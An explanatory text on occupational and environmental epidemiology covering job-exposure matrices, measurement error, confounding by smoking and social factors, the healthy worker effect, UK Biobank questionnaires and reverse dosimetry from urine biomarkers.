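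Five experienced French coders each worked through two matched sets of 326 descriptions, one by hand and one with OPERAS. The median time per description was 38 seconds with the program and about 61 without it. Pairs of coders also agreed more often on the most detailed occupation codes. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 to 0.70 with the program and 0.56 to 0.61 without. But two coders who see the same three suggestions could choose the same wrong one, so better agreement doesn't prove better accuracy.

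A slightly wrong job code may not matter much, because similar jobs tend to have similar exposures. Ohlander, Peters and Kromhout (2025) found in *A less detailed job axis in a quantitative job-exposure matrix* that a matrix with a coarser list of jobs gave a similar association between exposure and health effect.

### Two jobs with the same score

The Finnish matrix FINJEM is one of the best known job-exposure matrices, and researchers in other countries have adapted it. *Lifetime occupational exposure to metals and welding fumes, and risk of glioma* describes how it works. The matrix covers 311 occupational groups from 1945 to 2003 and about 90 factors. For each occupation, period and factor, it gives two numbers: P, the proportion of workers exposed, and L, the average level among exposed workers. If P is below 5%, FINJEM sets the level to zero.

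Epidemiologists often multiply the two. Suppose that in one job 20% of workers are exposed at 5 units, and in another job everyone is exposed at 1 unit. Both jobs score 1. Whether that is fair depends on how the chemical does its damage:

| How harm depends on exposure | Job with 20% at 5 units | Job with everyone at 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| One extra case per 1,000 people for each unit | 1 extra case per 1,000 workers | 1 extra case per 1,000 workers |
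| Each unit multiplies the risk by 1.35 | Average risk 1.70 times normal | Average risk 1.35 times normal |
| No harm below 3 units | 200 workers in 1,000 at risk | Nobody at risk |

The score works only in the first row. In the last row, a study that combined the two jobs would find some illness at a score of 1 and might conclude that 1 unit is dangerous, even though it harms no one.

*Aggregation of Exposure Level and Probability into a Single Metric* (Burstyn, Lavoue and van Tongeren, 2012) showed, mathematically and in simulations, that the product creates errors that differ between people who fall ill and people who stay well. In the first job, for example, someone whom the chemical made ill was exposed at 5 units, so their score of 1 is 4 too low, while most of the healthy workers had no exposure, so their score is 1 too high. In some of the simulations this error exaggerated a real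 effect, although researchers often assume that errors in a matrix can only hide one. The bias was smaller when jobs with many exposed workers also had high levels, and when L was an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, which gives less weight to high values.

Anyone with access to the separate columns can avoid the problem by keeping P and L apart, for example by treating the first job as a one-in-five chance of 5 units. This keeps more of what the Finnish hygienists knew, but it still doesn't identify which fifth of the workers were exposed.

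### Group averages and bad instruments

Even if every cell gives the correct average, nearly every worker's exposure differs from it. This may have little effect on an estimate of risk. Assigning everyone in a job the job's average produces what statisticians call Berkson error, in which true values scatter around the assigned one. This differs from classical error, in which measurements scatter around the true value, as with an imprecise dust meter.

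In an invented example, each unit of true exposure costs a worker 10 milliliters of lung capacity. Two small studies have errors of the same size, always 2 units up or down:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix:** exposure on record | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| True exposure | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Capacity lost (ml) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| **Personal meter:** exposure on record | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
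| True exposure | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Capacity lost (ml) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

With the matrix, workers assigned 2 units lost 20 milliliters on average, and those assigned 6 units lost 60. The difference is 40 milliliters over 4 units, or 10 per unit, which is correct. With the meters, the average loss was 20 milliliters at a reading of 0, 40 at a reading of 4 and 60 at a reading of 8. The researcher would conclude that workers lost only 5 milliliters per unit.

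The general rule for classical error is:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true exposure ÷ (variance of true exposure + variance of error)

Both variances are 4 in the example, so the estimate is half the true effect. Berkson error doesn't shrink the estimate this way as long as the effect follows a straight line, because the deviations within each job cancel out. But it does make the estimate less precise. In the matrix study, two workers with the same recorded exposure differ by 40 milliliters, so researchers need more people to see the trend. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* describes the same contrast and notes that both kinds of error make a study less likely to detect a real effect.

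The reassuring result for group averages depends on conditions that real workplaces often break. Hoffmann, Laurier and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, tested this on the radon records of 5,086 French uranium miners. They invented lung cancer deaths with a known link to radon, added errors to the exposures, and then estimated the link as if the records were exact. With errors as large as one might expect for the earliest years of mining, the estimates fell short by these amounts:

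| Error | Risk rises in a straight line | Risk rises exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| Group average, new deviation every year | 7% | 38% |
| Group average, each worker's deviation lasts | 20% | 62% |
| Personal measurement, new error every year | 13% | 59% |
| Personal measurement, each worker's error lasts | 39% | 81% |

Group averages performed better than personal measurements in every comparison, but they performed poorly when risk curved upward with exposure or when the same workers always had above-average exposure. Smaller errors distorted the results much less, by at most 5% when risk rose in a straight line with exposure.

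A worker's habits can cause a lasting error in exposure estimates based on his job title. When the mines began to measure radon for each miner, a comparison showed that the group method had substantially underestimated some men's exposure but not others'. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that some miners spent their breaks in forbidden areas with little airflow to get away from the strong ventilation draft. A miner who did this received more radon than his job title implied, year after year. The people who installed the fans apparently did not foresee that miners would find the draft unpleasant.

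A matrix can also have the wrong average exposure for a whole job, for example if experts projected recent conditions back into the 1940s. Everyone in that job then has the same error, so the deviations no longer cancel out.

### How much workers in one job differ

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Within- and Between-Worker Components of Occupational Exposure* (Kromhout, Symanski and Rappaport, 1993) used repeated measurements from the same workers to test whether people with the same job title in the same factory have similar exposures. The data covered 1,574 workers in 165 such groups. Only 42 groups had 95% of their workers' average exposures within a factor of two. The range was more than tenfold in almost 30% of the groups and more than fiftyfold in 10%.

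In a typical group, the average exposure of a worker near the top was about four times that of a worker near the bottom. A single worker's exposure varied about fifteenfold from day to day. The D statistic used for the time-activity diaries, which is the share of variation between people, was about 0.21 here, close to its value for children's time outdoors.

Kromhout and colleagues found that whether people worked indoors or outdoors and whether the process ran continuously explained 41% of the differences between groups in day-to-day variation. Similar factors explained only 13% of the differences in how much workers varied from each other, and they thought work style and the mix of tasks were more likely causes. Many occupational epidemiologists also think that workers' own behavior accounts for much of the spread within a job and that a job-exposure matrix can hardly capture it. The evidence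 in this study is indirect, because nobody recorded how individuals worked. Skin exposure did vary more between workers than exposure to gases, as one would expect if personal habits mattered, but all of those data came from the rubber industry.

More recently, Kromhout and Heederik (2026), in *Using job exposure matrices to estimate an individual's exposure for compensation?*, analyzed more than 80,000 repeated measurements to see how much exposure varies among workers with the same job, both within and across companies. For dust and other particles, a worker one standard deviation above the job's median typically had 2.5 times the median exposure. The factor was smaller for gases and larger for biological agents. If exposures follow the usual lognormal curve, the central 95% of workers in a job span a 36-fold range of exposure to dust and other particles. That is far wider than the typical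 range within one factory in the 1993 data, which suggests that, for dust at least, the workplace matters more than the individual's way of working.

This spread is tolerable in a study of thousands of people but not when an official must decide whether one sick worker qualifies for compensation. A claimant with an unusually dirty job may be credited with too little exposure to qualify because colleagues elsewhere had cleaner jobs. To allow for this, the Dutch compensation scheme multiplies the figure from the matrix by a default factor. Suppose the scheme required 20 units and the matrix gave a carpenter 12. With a factor of 2.5, the carpenter's exposure would count as 30 and the claim could go ahead. Roughly five in six people in the same job would have a true exposure below that, so the scheme errs in the claimant's favor. Fadel, Evanoff and colleagues (2020), in *Not just a research method*,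 argue that matrices can support compensation decisions if officials use them cautiously.

### When workers and experts disagree

Workers' answers about their own jobs often conflict with expert ratings, so asking them may not solve the problem of averages. Sembajwe, Quinn and colleagues (2010), in *The Influence of Sociodemographic Characteristics on Agreement*, surveyed 1,282 union members at 14 American worksites, including school bus drivers, grocery workers and meat packers. Two or three hygienists walked through each site and rated every job as low, medium or high for noise, dust, awkward postures and other hazards. Workers and hygienists gave the same rating less than half the time.

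The disagreements followed social lines. The table shows how likely one group was, relative to another, to rate its own exposure higher than the hygienists had:

| Groups compared | Noise | Awkward shoulder posture | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, relative to men | 1.57 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| Black workers, relative to white workers | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Paid under $10.55 an hour, relative to higher paid | 2.08 | 2.45 | 1.51 |
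| Born outside the US, relative to born there | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.37 |

We can't tell from these numbers who was right. Women may get different tasks from men under the same job title, which a hygienist could miss in a single visit, or they may judge the same tasks differently. Workers may also compare their job with earlier ones, so someone who came from a louder workplace may call this one quiet. Pain also affects what workers report. Evanoff and colleagues found that workers in pain reported more strain than pain-free workers in the same job on 21 of 26 questions, and built their matrix from the pain-free workers alone.

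Whether a study uses self-reports or a job-exposure matrix can change its result. Damerau, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of self-reported and job-exposure matrix assessed workplace inhalant exposures*, studied 4,811 employed people in Hamburg. About 22% said they had at some time worked with vapors, gases, dusts or fumes, while a British matrix classified 31% as exposed. Agreement between the two methods, measured by kappa, was 0.29, and it was lowest for the least skilled and the most skilled jobs. People who reported exposure had about 1.5 times the odds of narrowed airways by one of two medical standards, but exposure as classified by the matrix had no clear association with narrowed airways by either standard.

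People with breathing trouble may be more likely to remember the dust. The matrix may also have been too crude, since it gave everyone in an occupation the same yes or no, and the researchers had to convert German job codes into British ones through two other classifications. The data fit both explanations.

### Separate tables for men and women

One response to these differences is to give men and women separate entries. In *Development of a gender-specific European job exposure matrix (EuroJEM) for physical workload*, Solovieva, Descatha and colleagues (2025) merged national matrices from Finland, France, Norway and Sweden, all based on workers' reports. Where the matrices differed, a panel with two researchers from each country settled on a value. Men and women had the same exposure categories in 242 of 374 occupations (65%). Their categories differed most often for heavy lifting (58 occupations)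 and least often for kneeling or squatting (9).

The merged matrix predicted back pain in all four countries. In jobs with a lot of heavy lifting, hard breathing or bending, the odds of low-back pain were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high as in other jobs, for both sexes. But the national tables sometimes differed widely. For the same group of French men, the Nordic tables classified 20.9% as having heavy-lifting jobs, while the French table classified 5.0% that way. The French table used data only from pain-free workers, which may explain part of the gap.

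Separate entries for men and women correct for any difference in their tasks. Because the matrix rests on self-reports, they could also build in a difference in how men and women answer questions. Instrument readings avoid this problem, and *Development of a quantitative job exposure matrix* presents a table for pregnant workers that combines them with expert ratings. In that table, differences between jobs accounted for 56% of the variation in standing and 45% in bending forward. In the French matrix, job codes explained 41% of the variation overall, ranging from 5% for reaching behind one's back to 55% for standing.

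### Matrices of how work feels

Some matrices cover more than physical exposure. *Capturing occupational risk of airborne disease* estimates each job's risk of infection by scoring the number and nature of the worker's contacts with other people and their physical closeness. Others cover psychosocial conditions such as job strain, the combination of heavy demands and little control over one's work.

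Hermansen and Le (2026), in *An Occupational Job Strain Index based on five Norwegian nationwide surveys*, describe a table built from telephone interviews with 43,977 people between 2006 and 2019. Four questions are about demands, such as conflicting requests or too few resources. Six are about control, such as whether people decide their own pace, use their skills or find the work monotonous. For the amount of work, the median answer was 2 on a five-point scale, so anyone who answered 3 (once a week) or more counted as exposed. The researchers then calculated the percentage of exposed people in each of 268 job groups and split the groups at the median into exposed and unexposed.

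Researchers can assign these values to anyone whose occupation and gender are recorded in Norway's national registers. A welder who never answered the survey can then be given a value for feeling rushed at work, based on other welders' answers. Averaging over colleagues also reduces a bias that comes from asking workers directly, since people who are depressed may describe their work as harder than it is. Hermansen and Le warn that averaging does not remove this bias, because unhealthy workers may still push up the average for their job.

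Matrices from other countries include more personal questions. The matrix in *Psychosocial working conditions and the risk of depression and anxiety disorders*, based on 5,387 Danish employees, covers whether their work is emotionally demanding and whether they get emotionally involved in it. *Validation of JEM Soignances Job-Exposure Matrix Through Comparison with Self-Reported Exposures* compares a French matrix for healthcare workers with individual answers. That matrix covers the imbalance between the effort people put in and the reward they feel they get.

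These tables come closer to reasons than the time-activity diaries do, since they record how people experience their days as well as how they spend them. But each cell is still a rate. If the table shows that a large share of nurses find their work emotionally draining, an AI could make a fair guess about a nurse it knew nothing else about. The table does not show what drains them, or whether a particular nurse will quit, ask for fewer shifts or carry on. A link between strain and illness also does not prove that strain is the cause, because people in high-strain jobs may smoke more and earn less.

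## Smoking, income and other social facts in epidemiological records

A job-exposure matrix estimates what people breathed at work, but their health also depends on whether they smoked, how much they drank and how good their housing was. If solvent workers smoke more than office workers, they will get more lung cancer even if the solvent is harmless. Smoking is then a confounder, like the anglers' beer in the lake example. IARC's *Confounding*, a 2024 guide from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, adds that a confounder is typically not a result of the exposure.

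Income, education, race and housing usually confound less directly. Poorer people are more likely to live beside a factory or a busy road, and also to smoke and have damp homes. Access to care matters because people get more diagnoses when they see a doctor often, so a chemical can look harmful just because the people exposed to it live near a good hospital.

### What UK Biobank asks

UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. UK Biobank's *Touch-screen questionnaire* covers nearly every one of these possible confounders, usually in several ways:

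| Subject | What participants report |
|---|---|
| Smoking | Type of tobacco, cigarettes a day, ages at starting and stopping, attempts to quit, hours a week near other people's smoke |
| Alcohol | How often they drink, amounts of wine, beer and spirits, whether with meals, change over ten years |
| Income | Household income before tax, in five bands from under £18,000 to over £100,000 |
| Education | Qualifications and age at leaving full-time education |
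| Race | Ethnic group and background, country of birth, year of arrival in the UK |
| Housing | Type of home, owned or rented, heating, years at the address, who lives there, number of cars |
| Work | Hours, distance from home, heavy lifting, night shifts |

Access to care comes mostly from medical records, which show the care that people received and not the care they went without.

UK Biobank's *Touch Screen Questionnaire* (2011), a manual for its staff, gives the reasons for asking sensitive questions. Income is "one marker of socioeconomic status and deprivation", and ethnicity "may alter risk of illness and exposure to certain lifestyles".

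Some of the questions go well beyond what an adjustment for smoking needs. Former smokers choose a reason for stopping from a short list (illness, a doctor's advice, health as a precaution, money) and estimate how likely they are to start again. Among 38,205 former smokers in the China Kadoorie Biobank, a similar study, 49% said they stopped because of physical illness, 26% because they worried about their health, 5% because of money and 2% because their family objected. These answers are useful to an analyst because, if about half of quitters stopped after falling ill, recent quitters may look less healthy than people who still smoke.

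UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people and 5.5% took part, according to *Association Between Socioeconomic Status and Neuropsychiatric Symptoms in the UK Biobank*. In *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a 2026 analysis of the same data, 64,269 participants, about one in eight, had not given their household income or did not know it.

### The bias formula

When a study has no data on a confounder, an epidemiologist can still estimate how much damage it might do. Suppose that nonsmokers get a disease at a rate of 1 and smokers at a rate of RR (the relative risk). A group in which a share *p* of the people smoke then has an average rate of p(RR − 1) + 1. Dividing the rate for the exposed group by the rate for the unexposed group gives the false excess that smoking alone would produce:

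bias = [p1(RR − 1) + 1] ÷ [p0(RR − 1) + 1]

Here p1 is the share of smokers among the exposed, and p0 is the share among the unexposed. If 60% of solvent workers and 40% of the comparison group smoke, and smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10, the bias is 6.4 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.39. The solvent workers would have 39% more lung cancer than the comparison group even if the solvent had no effect. If the study found a relative risk of 2.0, the corrected figure would be 2.0 ÷ 1.39, or 1.44.

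A relative risk of 10 is realistic for smoking and lung cancer. *Low radon exposures and lung cancer risk* analyzed three groups of uranium miners whose records had no smoking data, and corrected for smoking with relative risks from earlier research, 8.96 for current smokers and 3.85 for former smokers. *Risk assessment of diesel exhaust and lung cancer* made the same kind of correction for diesel workers, using a relative risk between 14 and 19, and reduced an observed ratio of 1.40 to 1.24.

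| Case | Smokers among exposed | Smokers among unexposed | RR for smoking | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent and lung cancer (invented) | 60% | 40% | 10 | 1.39 |
| Solvent and a disease barely linked to smoking (invented) | 60% | 40% | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Diesel workers and lung cancer | 47.1% | 40.9% | 14 | 1.13 |

A confounder has to have strong links to both the exposure and the disease to do much harm. To explain away a relative risk of 2 entirely, it must at least double the risk of the disease and be at least twice as common among the exposed. If nobody can name the confounder, epidemiologists sometimes calculate an "E-value", the strength that both links would need if they were equally strong:

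E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 2.0, the E-value is about 3.4, meaning that an unmeasured confounder could fully explain the association if it were linked to both the exposure and the disease by relative risks of about 3.4 each. IARC warns that one of these links can be weaker than this if the other is stronger.

These calculations take a few minutes by hand, but Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* that researchers seldom estimate the size of a bias in the studies behind health risk assessments.

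### How much smoking matters in practice

Blair, Stewart and colleagues (2007), in *Methodological Issues Regarding Confounding and Exposure Misclassification in Epidemiological Studies*, argued that epidemiologists worry too much about confounding by smoking in studies of workers. In one study of lung cancer, they compared 36 odds ratios for different industries and occupations before and after adjustment for age and smoking. Twenty-six changed by 0.1 or less. The largest change was for furniture making, which fell from 1.7 to 1.3. They also cite Olav Axelson's calculation that smoking is unlikely to explain a relative risk above about 1.6 on its own.

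In a study of workers exposed to acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, the relative risk of lung cancer in the most exposed fifth was 1.7 both with and without adjustment for smoking. Confounding had seemed likely because the share of workers who had ever smoked rose from 62% in the least exposed fifth to 75% in the most exposed fifth. But if smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 10, that difference in smoking would bias the relative risk by a factor of only 1.18.

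Blair and colleagues say they did not review the literature thoroughly, and other studies have found much larger effects. *A reevaluation of selected mortality risks in the updated NCI/NIOSH acrylonitrile cohort* compared acrylonitrile workers with the general population of their states. At one plant, correcting for smoking lowered the lung cancer ratio from 1.88 to 0.66, which implies that smoking had biased the ratio upward by a factor of about 2.85. If smoking multiplies lung cancer risk by 10, a bias that large would require everyone at the plant to have smoked, compared with only about 28% of the state. The correction may have been too large, since a ratio of 0.66 would suggest that acrylonitrile prevents lung cancer, which nobody expects.

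The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. Workers at one factory tend to have similar incomes, schooling and habits, so comparing the more exposed with the less exposed removes much of the confounding that would remain in a comparison with the public. *Adjustment for tobacco smoking and alcohol consumption by simultaneous analysis*, a 2017 study of cancer by occupation, estimated that unadjusted lung cancer ratios ranged from 50% too low to 62% too high.

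Weak effects are much easier to distort than strong ones. Doi and Yoshinaga (2025), in *Impact of confounding by smoking on cancer risk estimates in cohort studies*, simulated 80,000 radiation workers, with a smoking rate of 30% among those who received no radiation. When a dose of 1 gray raised cancer deaths by 30%, leaving smoking out of the analysis overstated the effect of radiation by about 24% if the odds of smoking doubled at that dose, and by about 110% if the odds were 32 times as high, which means that about 93% of those workers smoked. If heavily exposed workers smoked less than others, the analysis understated the effect. When 1 gray instead multiplied cancer deaths by ten, even the strongest link with smoking changed the estimate by only about 3%.

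### Causal diagrams

Before adjusting for anything, an analyst has to decide which factors to adjust for. Many epidemiologists set out their assumptions in a causal diagram, which has a point for each factor and an arrow from each cause to its effect, with no loops. IARC's guide uses night work and breast cancer as an example. The number of children a woman has affects her risk of breast cancer and may affect whether she works nights:

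night work ← children → breast cancer

In this diagram, childbearing is a confounder and the analyst should adjust for it. Drinking also raises the risk of breast cancer, but night work may be what leads some women to drink:

night work → drinking → breast cancer

If night work leads women to drink more, drinking is one of the ways it does harm, and adjusting for drinking would hide part of the effect. But women who like to drink late may prefer night shifts. Drinking would then be a confounder, and the analyst would have to adjust for it.

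A survey taken once can't show whether night work leads people to drink more or heavier drinkers choose night work, because night workers would drink more in either case. To decide between the two, the analyst has to rely on a belief about how people choose jobs and how jobs change people. Records of what women drank before their first night shift would help, although something else, such as living alone, could still cause both the drinking and the night work. IARC says that a causal diagram drawn without knowledge of the subject is "largely speculative". Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. Researchers disagree about whether body weight is a confounder or an intermediate step between red meat and bowel cancer, but many studies found that adjusting for it hardly changed the result.

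Adjusting for the wrong factor, or selecting people by it, can also make unrelated things appear linked. Suppose that income and health are unrelated in a town where half the people are well off and half are healthy. People who are well off, healthy or both join a study at a rate of 8%, and people who are neither join at 1%. Among the participants, half of the well-off people are healthy, compared with 89% of the poorer ones. Poverty appears to improve health because poorer people were much more likely to join if they were healthy. A study that only one person in 20 agrees to join could easily be distorted in this way.

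### Healthy workers

Employers tend to hire people who are fit enough to work, and people who become seriously ill often leave. Workers therefore tend to have lower death rates than the general population, even in dangerous jobs. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect.

IARC's guide describes how researchers corrected for the healthy worker effect at an aluminum smelter. They calculated standardized mortality ratios, which compare the number of deaths with the number expected in the general population. The ratio was 2.27 for bladder cancer and 0.65 for a group of conditions that smelting should not affect, including diabetes and psychological disorders. The researchers treated the second ratio as a measure of how healthy the workforce was and divided the first by it, which raised the bladder cancer estimate to 3.47.

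The effect continues after hiring, because people who tolerate a job stay in it longer. Imagine 1,000 new workers at a dusty plant, of whom 200 have weak lungs. Over the next 20 years, 30% of those with weak lungs will die and 10% of the others, whatever work they do. The dust is unpleasant but kills nobody. Within five years, 150 workers with weak lungs leave, and so do 80 of the others:

| | Workers | Deaths | Share who die |
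|---|---|---|---|
| Left early | 230 | 53 | 23% |
| Stayed | 770 | 87 | 11% |

The workers who breathed the most dust are half as likely to die, so the dust appears to protect them. The same pattern could hide a mild harm. Adjusting for whether someone still works at the plant does not solve the problem, because leaving is a result of earlier exposure as well as a sign of poor health. Epidemiologists instead use g-methods, one of which estimates the risk from each year's exposure separately, using only what was known before that year.

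### Hormones and heart disease

For years, studies of women who chose whether to take hormones after menopause suggested that the hormones protect the heart. In the Nurses' Health Study, which follows American nurses by questionnaire, women who took hormones had about a 40% lower risk of serious coronary disease than women who had never taken them. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial that randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, reported 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group.

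The usual explanation is that women who chose hormones were richer, better educated and more careful about their health, but that seems to be only part of it. A nurse who started hormones and had a heart attack before her next two-yearly questionnaire was still recorded as a non-user. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' data as if they came from a trial, counting from the time each woman started hormones. The results were much closer to those of the randomized trial, and most of the remaining gap seemed to come from differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up.

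### People who take their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project tested clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in men who had already had a heart attack. The researchers compared men who took at least 80% of their capsules with men who took fewer, and reported these five-year death rates in 1980:

| | Took at least 80% | Took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.3% |

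The gap in the placebo row is bigger than the gap in the clofibrate row, though the placebo capsules contained no drug, so the first row's difference of almost ten deaths per hundred men is not evidence that clofibrate saved lives. Men who take their pills faithfully may also follow other advice, and men who are getting sicker may stop taking pills. Adjusting for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial narrowed the placebo gap only to 16.4% against 25.8%.

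In 2016, Eleanor Murray and Miguel Hernán reanalyzed the trial with newer methods and included what doctors had recorded about the men's health at later visits, which the first analysis had not used. Most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that a dataset can capture at least part of faithfulness.

### Social conditions as causes or markers

The World Health Organization defines the social determinants of health as the conditions in which people are born, grow, live, work and age. Researchers often measure them by neighborhood. *Social deprivation as a risk factor for COVID-19 mortality* uses the Townsend scores of UK Biobank participants, which combine census rates of unemployment, overcrowding, households without a car and households that don't own their home. Each participant gets the score of a postcode area with about 309 residents, so a wealthy person in a poor area counts as deprived.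 Like a job-exposure matrix, this method assigns a group's value to each of its members. The scores were also already several years old when people joined.

Measures of race lose detail too. That study divided participants into "white" and "other", while the obesity study used four groups, one of which combined Chinese people with Indians, Pakistanis and Bangladeshis.

Researchers disagree about whether race and income are causes of illness or only markers of other causes. Income looks like a cause, since money pays for heating, food and a flat without mold, and an experiment could test this by giving people money. But illness also reduces income, which explains part of the link. Race is harder to call a cause under the rule "no causation without manipulation", which the statistician Paul Holland popularized in 1986, because no experiment can assign a person a race. Others reply that the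 cause is how employers, landlords and doctors treat people of different races, which researchers can vary, for example by sending out identical job applications under different names.

What an adjusted figure means depends on what causes what. If discrimination lowers Black workers' pay, a study of racial differences in health that adjusts for income leaves out some of the harm that discrimination does. *Socioeconomic Status, Smoking, and Lung Cancer*, which pooled data on 16,550 people with lung cancer and 20,147 without, treats smoking as a step between low status and the disease. In a study of diesel fumes, smoking would instead be a confounder. Someone who only wants to know what diesel does can leave open whether race and income are causes or markers, because a good marker can serve for adjustment as well as a cause can. But good markers are hard to find, and IARC considers socioeconomic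 conditions almost impossible to measure well.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the federal government has stopped collecting or publishing some of these data. An executive order of January 2025 barred agencies from asking for gender identity on their forms, and federal health surveys dropped the question. In February 2025, EPA took down EJScreen, a public tool that mapped pollution alongside income and race. In September 2025, the Department of Agriculture announced that it would end its yearly survey of whether households can afford enough food. The categories for race are also changing. A 2024 standard merges the questions on race and Hispanic origin and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, and agencies had five years to adopt it. Some people previously counted as white will then be in another group, so adjusting for race will not mean quite the same thing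 in older and newer data.

Since February 10, 2026, UK Biobank has been able to receive coded records from family doctors in England for participants who consented. Our Future Health, a newer and larger British cohort, had questionnaires from 2,021,810 people by June 2026, according to its *New and enhanced data sets added to our researcher database* (2026). The questionnaire has 286 questions, covering topics such as income, employment history, education, household and alcohol (Our Future Health, *Data and cohort*).

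### What is left after deleting the columns

A developer who wanted an AI to study chemicals without learning about people could delete smoking, income and race from its data. The AI's estimates would then be wrong by the amounts above, in either direction, and it would have no way to calculate the error. Even a column that records whether someone has ever smoked loses a lot of information, because it groups together people who smoked very different amounts. UK Biobank also calculates pack-years, where one pack-year is 20 cigarettes a day for a year. Among 4,589 smokers and former smokers at a recent visit, a tenth had fewer than 4 pack-years and a tenth had more than 38.

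Much of the information would survive the deletion, however, because habits go along with other facts. Suppose that the solvent study loses its smoking column but keeps education (the numbers are invented):

| | Solvent workers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who left school early | 80% | 40% |
| Smokers among those who left school early | 65% | 55% |
| Smokers among the rest | 40% | 30% |
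| Smokers overall | 60% | 40% |

Comparing only people with the same education reduces the false excess from 39% to 15% among early school leavers and 24% among the rest, which removes roughly half of the error caused by the missing smoking data. An AI given the smoking rates for these groups from another source could also estimate that a solvent worker who left school early has a 65% chance of being a smoker, and that a better-educated person in the comparison group has a 30% chance.

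Epidemiologists deliberately use social facts such as sex and religion as substitutes for data on smoking and drinking. IARC's guide describes a study of opium and esophageal cancer in Iran, where very few women use tobacco. The link was about as strong among women as among men, so smoking probably did not explain it. Studies of Seventh-day Adventists, who mostly don't smoke or drink, use religion in the same way.

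Researchers can even estimate people's habits from their diseases. The 2017 study of cancer by occupation had to estimate smoking and drinking without asking anyone about them. Tobacco and alcohol each cause several kinds of cancer, so if an occupation has high rates of all the cancers linked to tobacco, its members probably smoke a lot. The study found high rates of the cancers linked to both tobacco and alcohol among waiters and low rates among farmers, in line with surveys from Norway and Sweden. However, work can also cause lung cancer, the best indicator of smoking, so the method could mistake the effects of a dangerous dust for those of smoking.

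The reasons for people's behavior are harder to recover than rates and patterns. If UK Biobank deleted the question about why people stopped smoking, the job and education columns would not replace it, but medical records might. If a man had a heart attack in March and his doctor recorded him as a former smoker in April, an AI that had seen many such records could make a good guess at why he quit.

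## Reading behavior back from blood, urine and sewage

Much of what people smoke, drink, swallow or rub into their skin leaves the body in urine, often in a changed form. Researchers can measure what comes out and estimate what went in, without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. They use doubly labelled water to do this for energy, and similar methods for tobacco, drugs, medicines and some foods. These methods can be applied to one person or to the sewage of a whole city.

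### From urine back to intake

The intake equation starts from behavior and gives a dose. Reverse dosimetry starts from a biomarker, a substance measured in the body that shows an exposure or a behavior, and calculates the intake that would explain it. Pirow, Bernauer and colleagues (2024), in *Mono-n-hexyl phthalate*, used it to estimate how much of a plasticizer Germans take in, from a metabolite (a breakdown product) in their urine:

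daily intake = concentration in urine × daily urine per kilogram of body weight ÷ fraction excreted × (molecular weight of the plasticizer ÷ molecular weight of the metabolite)

The fraction excreted is the share of swallowed molecules that appear in the urine as the metabolite within a day. Pirow and colleagues used 0.69, a value from a related chemical. The highest adult sample had 45.7 micrograms of the metabolite per liter, and adults pass about 0.025 liters of urine a day per kilogram of body weight. The intake was therefore 45.7 × 0.025 ÷ 0.69 × 1.34, or about 2.2 micrograms per kilogram per day. Pirow and colleagues put the tolerable intake at 63.

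Working out what people did to get this dose is harder. Among young children at German daycare centers, the share with the metabolite in their urine rose from 26% in 2017–2018 to 61% in 2020–2021. The European Union bans the plasticizer in cosmetics, but it may get into sunscreen as an impurity, and German authorities have found it in plastic sandals. Based on Pirow and colleagues' values for sunscreen, a toddler who wears a lot of the most contaminated product would absorb about 0.8 micrograms per kilogram a day, which is more than the estimated intake of 95% of the children in the later group. Sunscreen could therefore explain most of the measurements, but the urine results would be the same if the plasticizer came from something else.

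### Why one sample says little about habits

The half-life of a chemical is the time the body takes to get rid of half of it. With a half-life of six hours, a sixteenth is left after one day and about one part in 4,000 after three. Suppose a man takes in such a chemical only from the canned soup he eats every Sunday. He would look heavily exposed in a sample from Sunday evening and unexposed in one from Wednesday.

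Researchers often take only one sample anyway. According to *How Many Urine Samples Are Needed to Accurately Assess Exposure*, 41 of 45 studies relied on a single urine sample per person to measure bisphenol A, a short-lived chemical used in some plastics and can linings. *Exposure Classification and Temporal Variability in Urinary Bisphenol A Concentrations* measures the problem with the intraclass correlation coefficient, another name for the D statistic from the time-activity diaries.

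If D is 0.2 and a study averages *n* well-spaced samples per person, the reliability of the average is nD ÷ (1 + (n − 1)D). By the formula for classical error, a study would find this share of the true effect:

| Samples per person | Share of the true effect found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 16 | 80% |

Researchers can misjudge the size of a dose even when they know that someone has just taken it. In *Integrated human toxicokinetics of acetamiprid using urine, blood, and feces data*, Wieland, Noorlander and colleagues (2026) gave four volunteers a small amount of the insecticide. Its main metabolite peaked in their urine 5 to 46 hours later. The researchers then tested three methods of calculating a dose backward from measurements, using data from an earlier study in which three men had swallowed known doses of about 2 milligrams. The estimates ranged from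 0.37 to 3.68 times the true dose.

The most common method divides the amount in a day's urine by the fraction excreted. Its estimates were 2.3 to 3.7 times the true dose. Wieland and colleagues had used a fraction of 0.12, while the group that dosed the three men had reported 0.27 to 0.39. With 0.33, the estimates would have been 0.8 to 1.3 times the true dose. A formula with only one biological constant can therefore be wrong by a factor of three because people differ in that constant.

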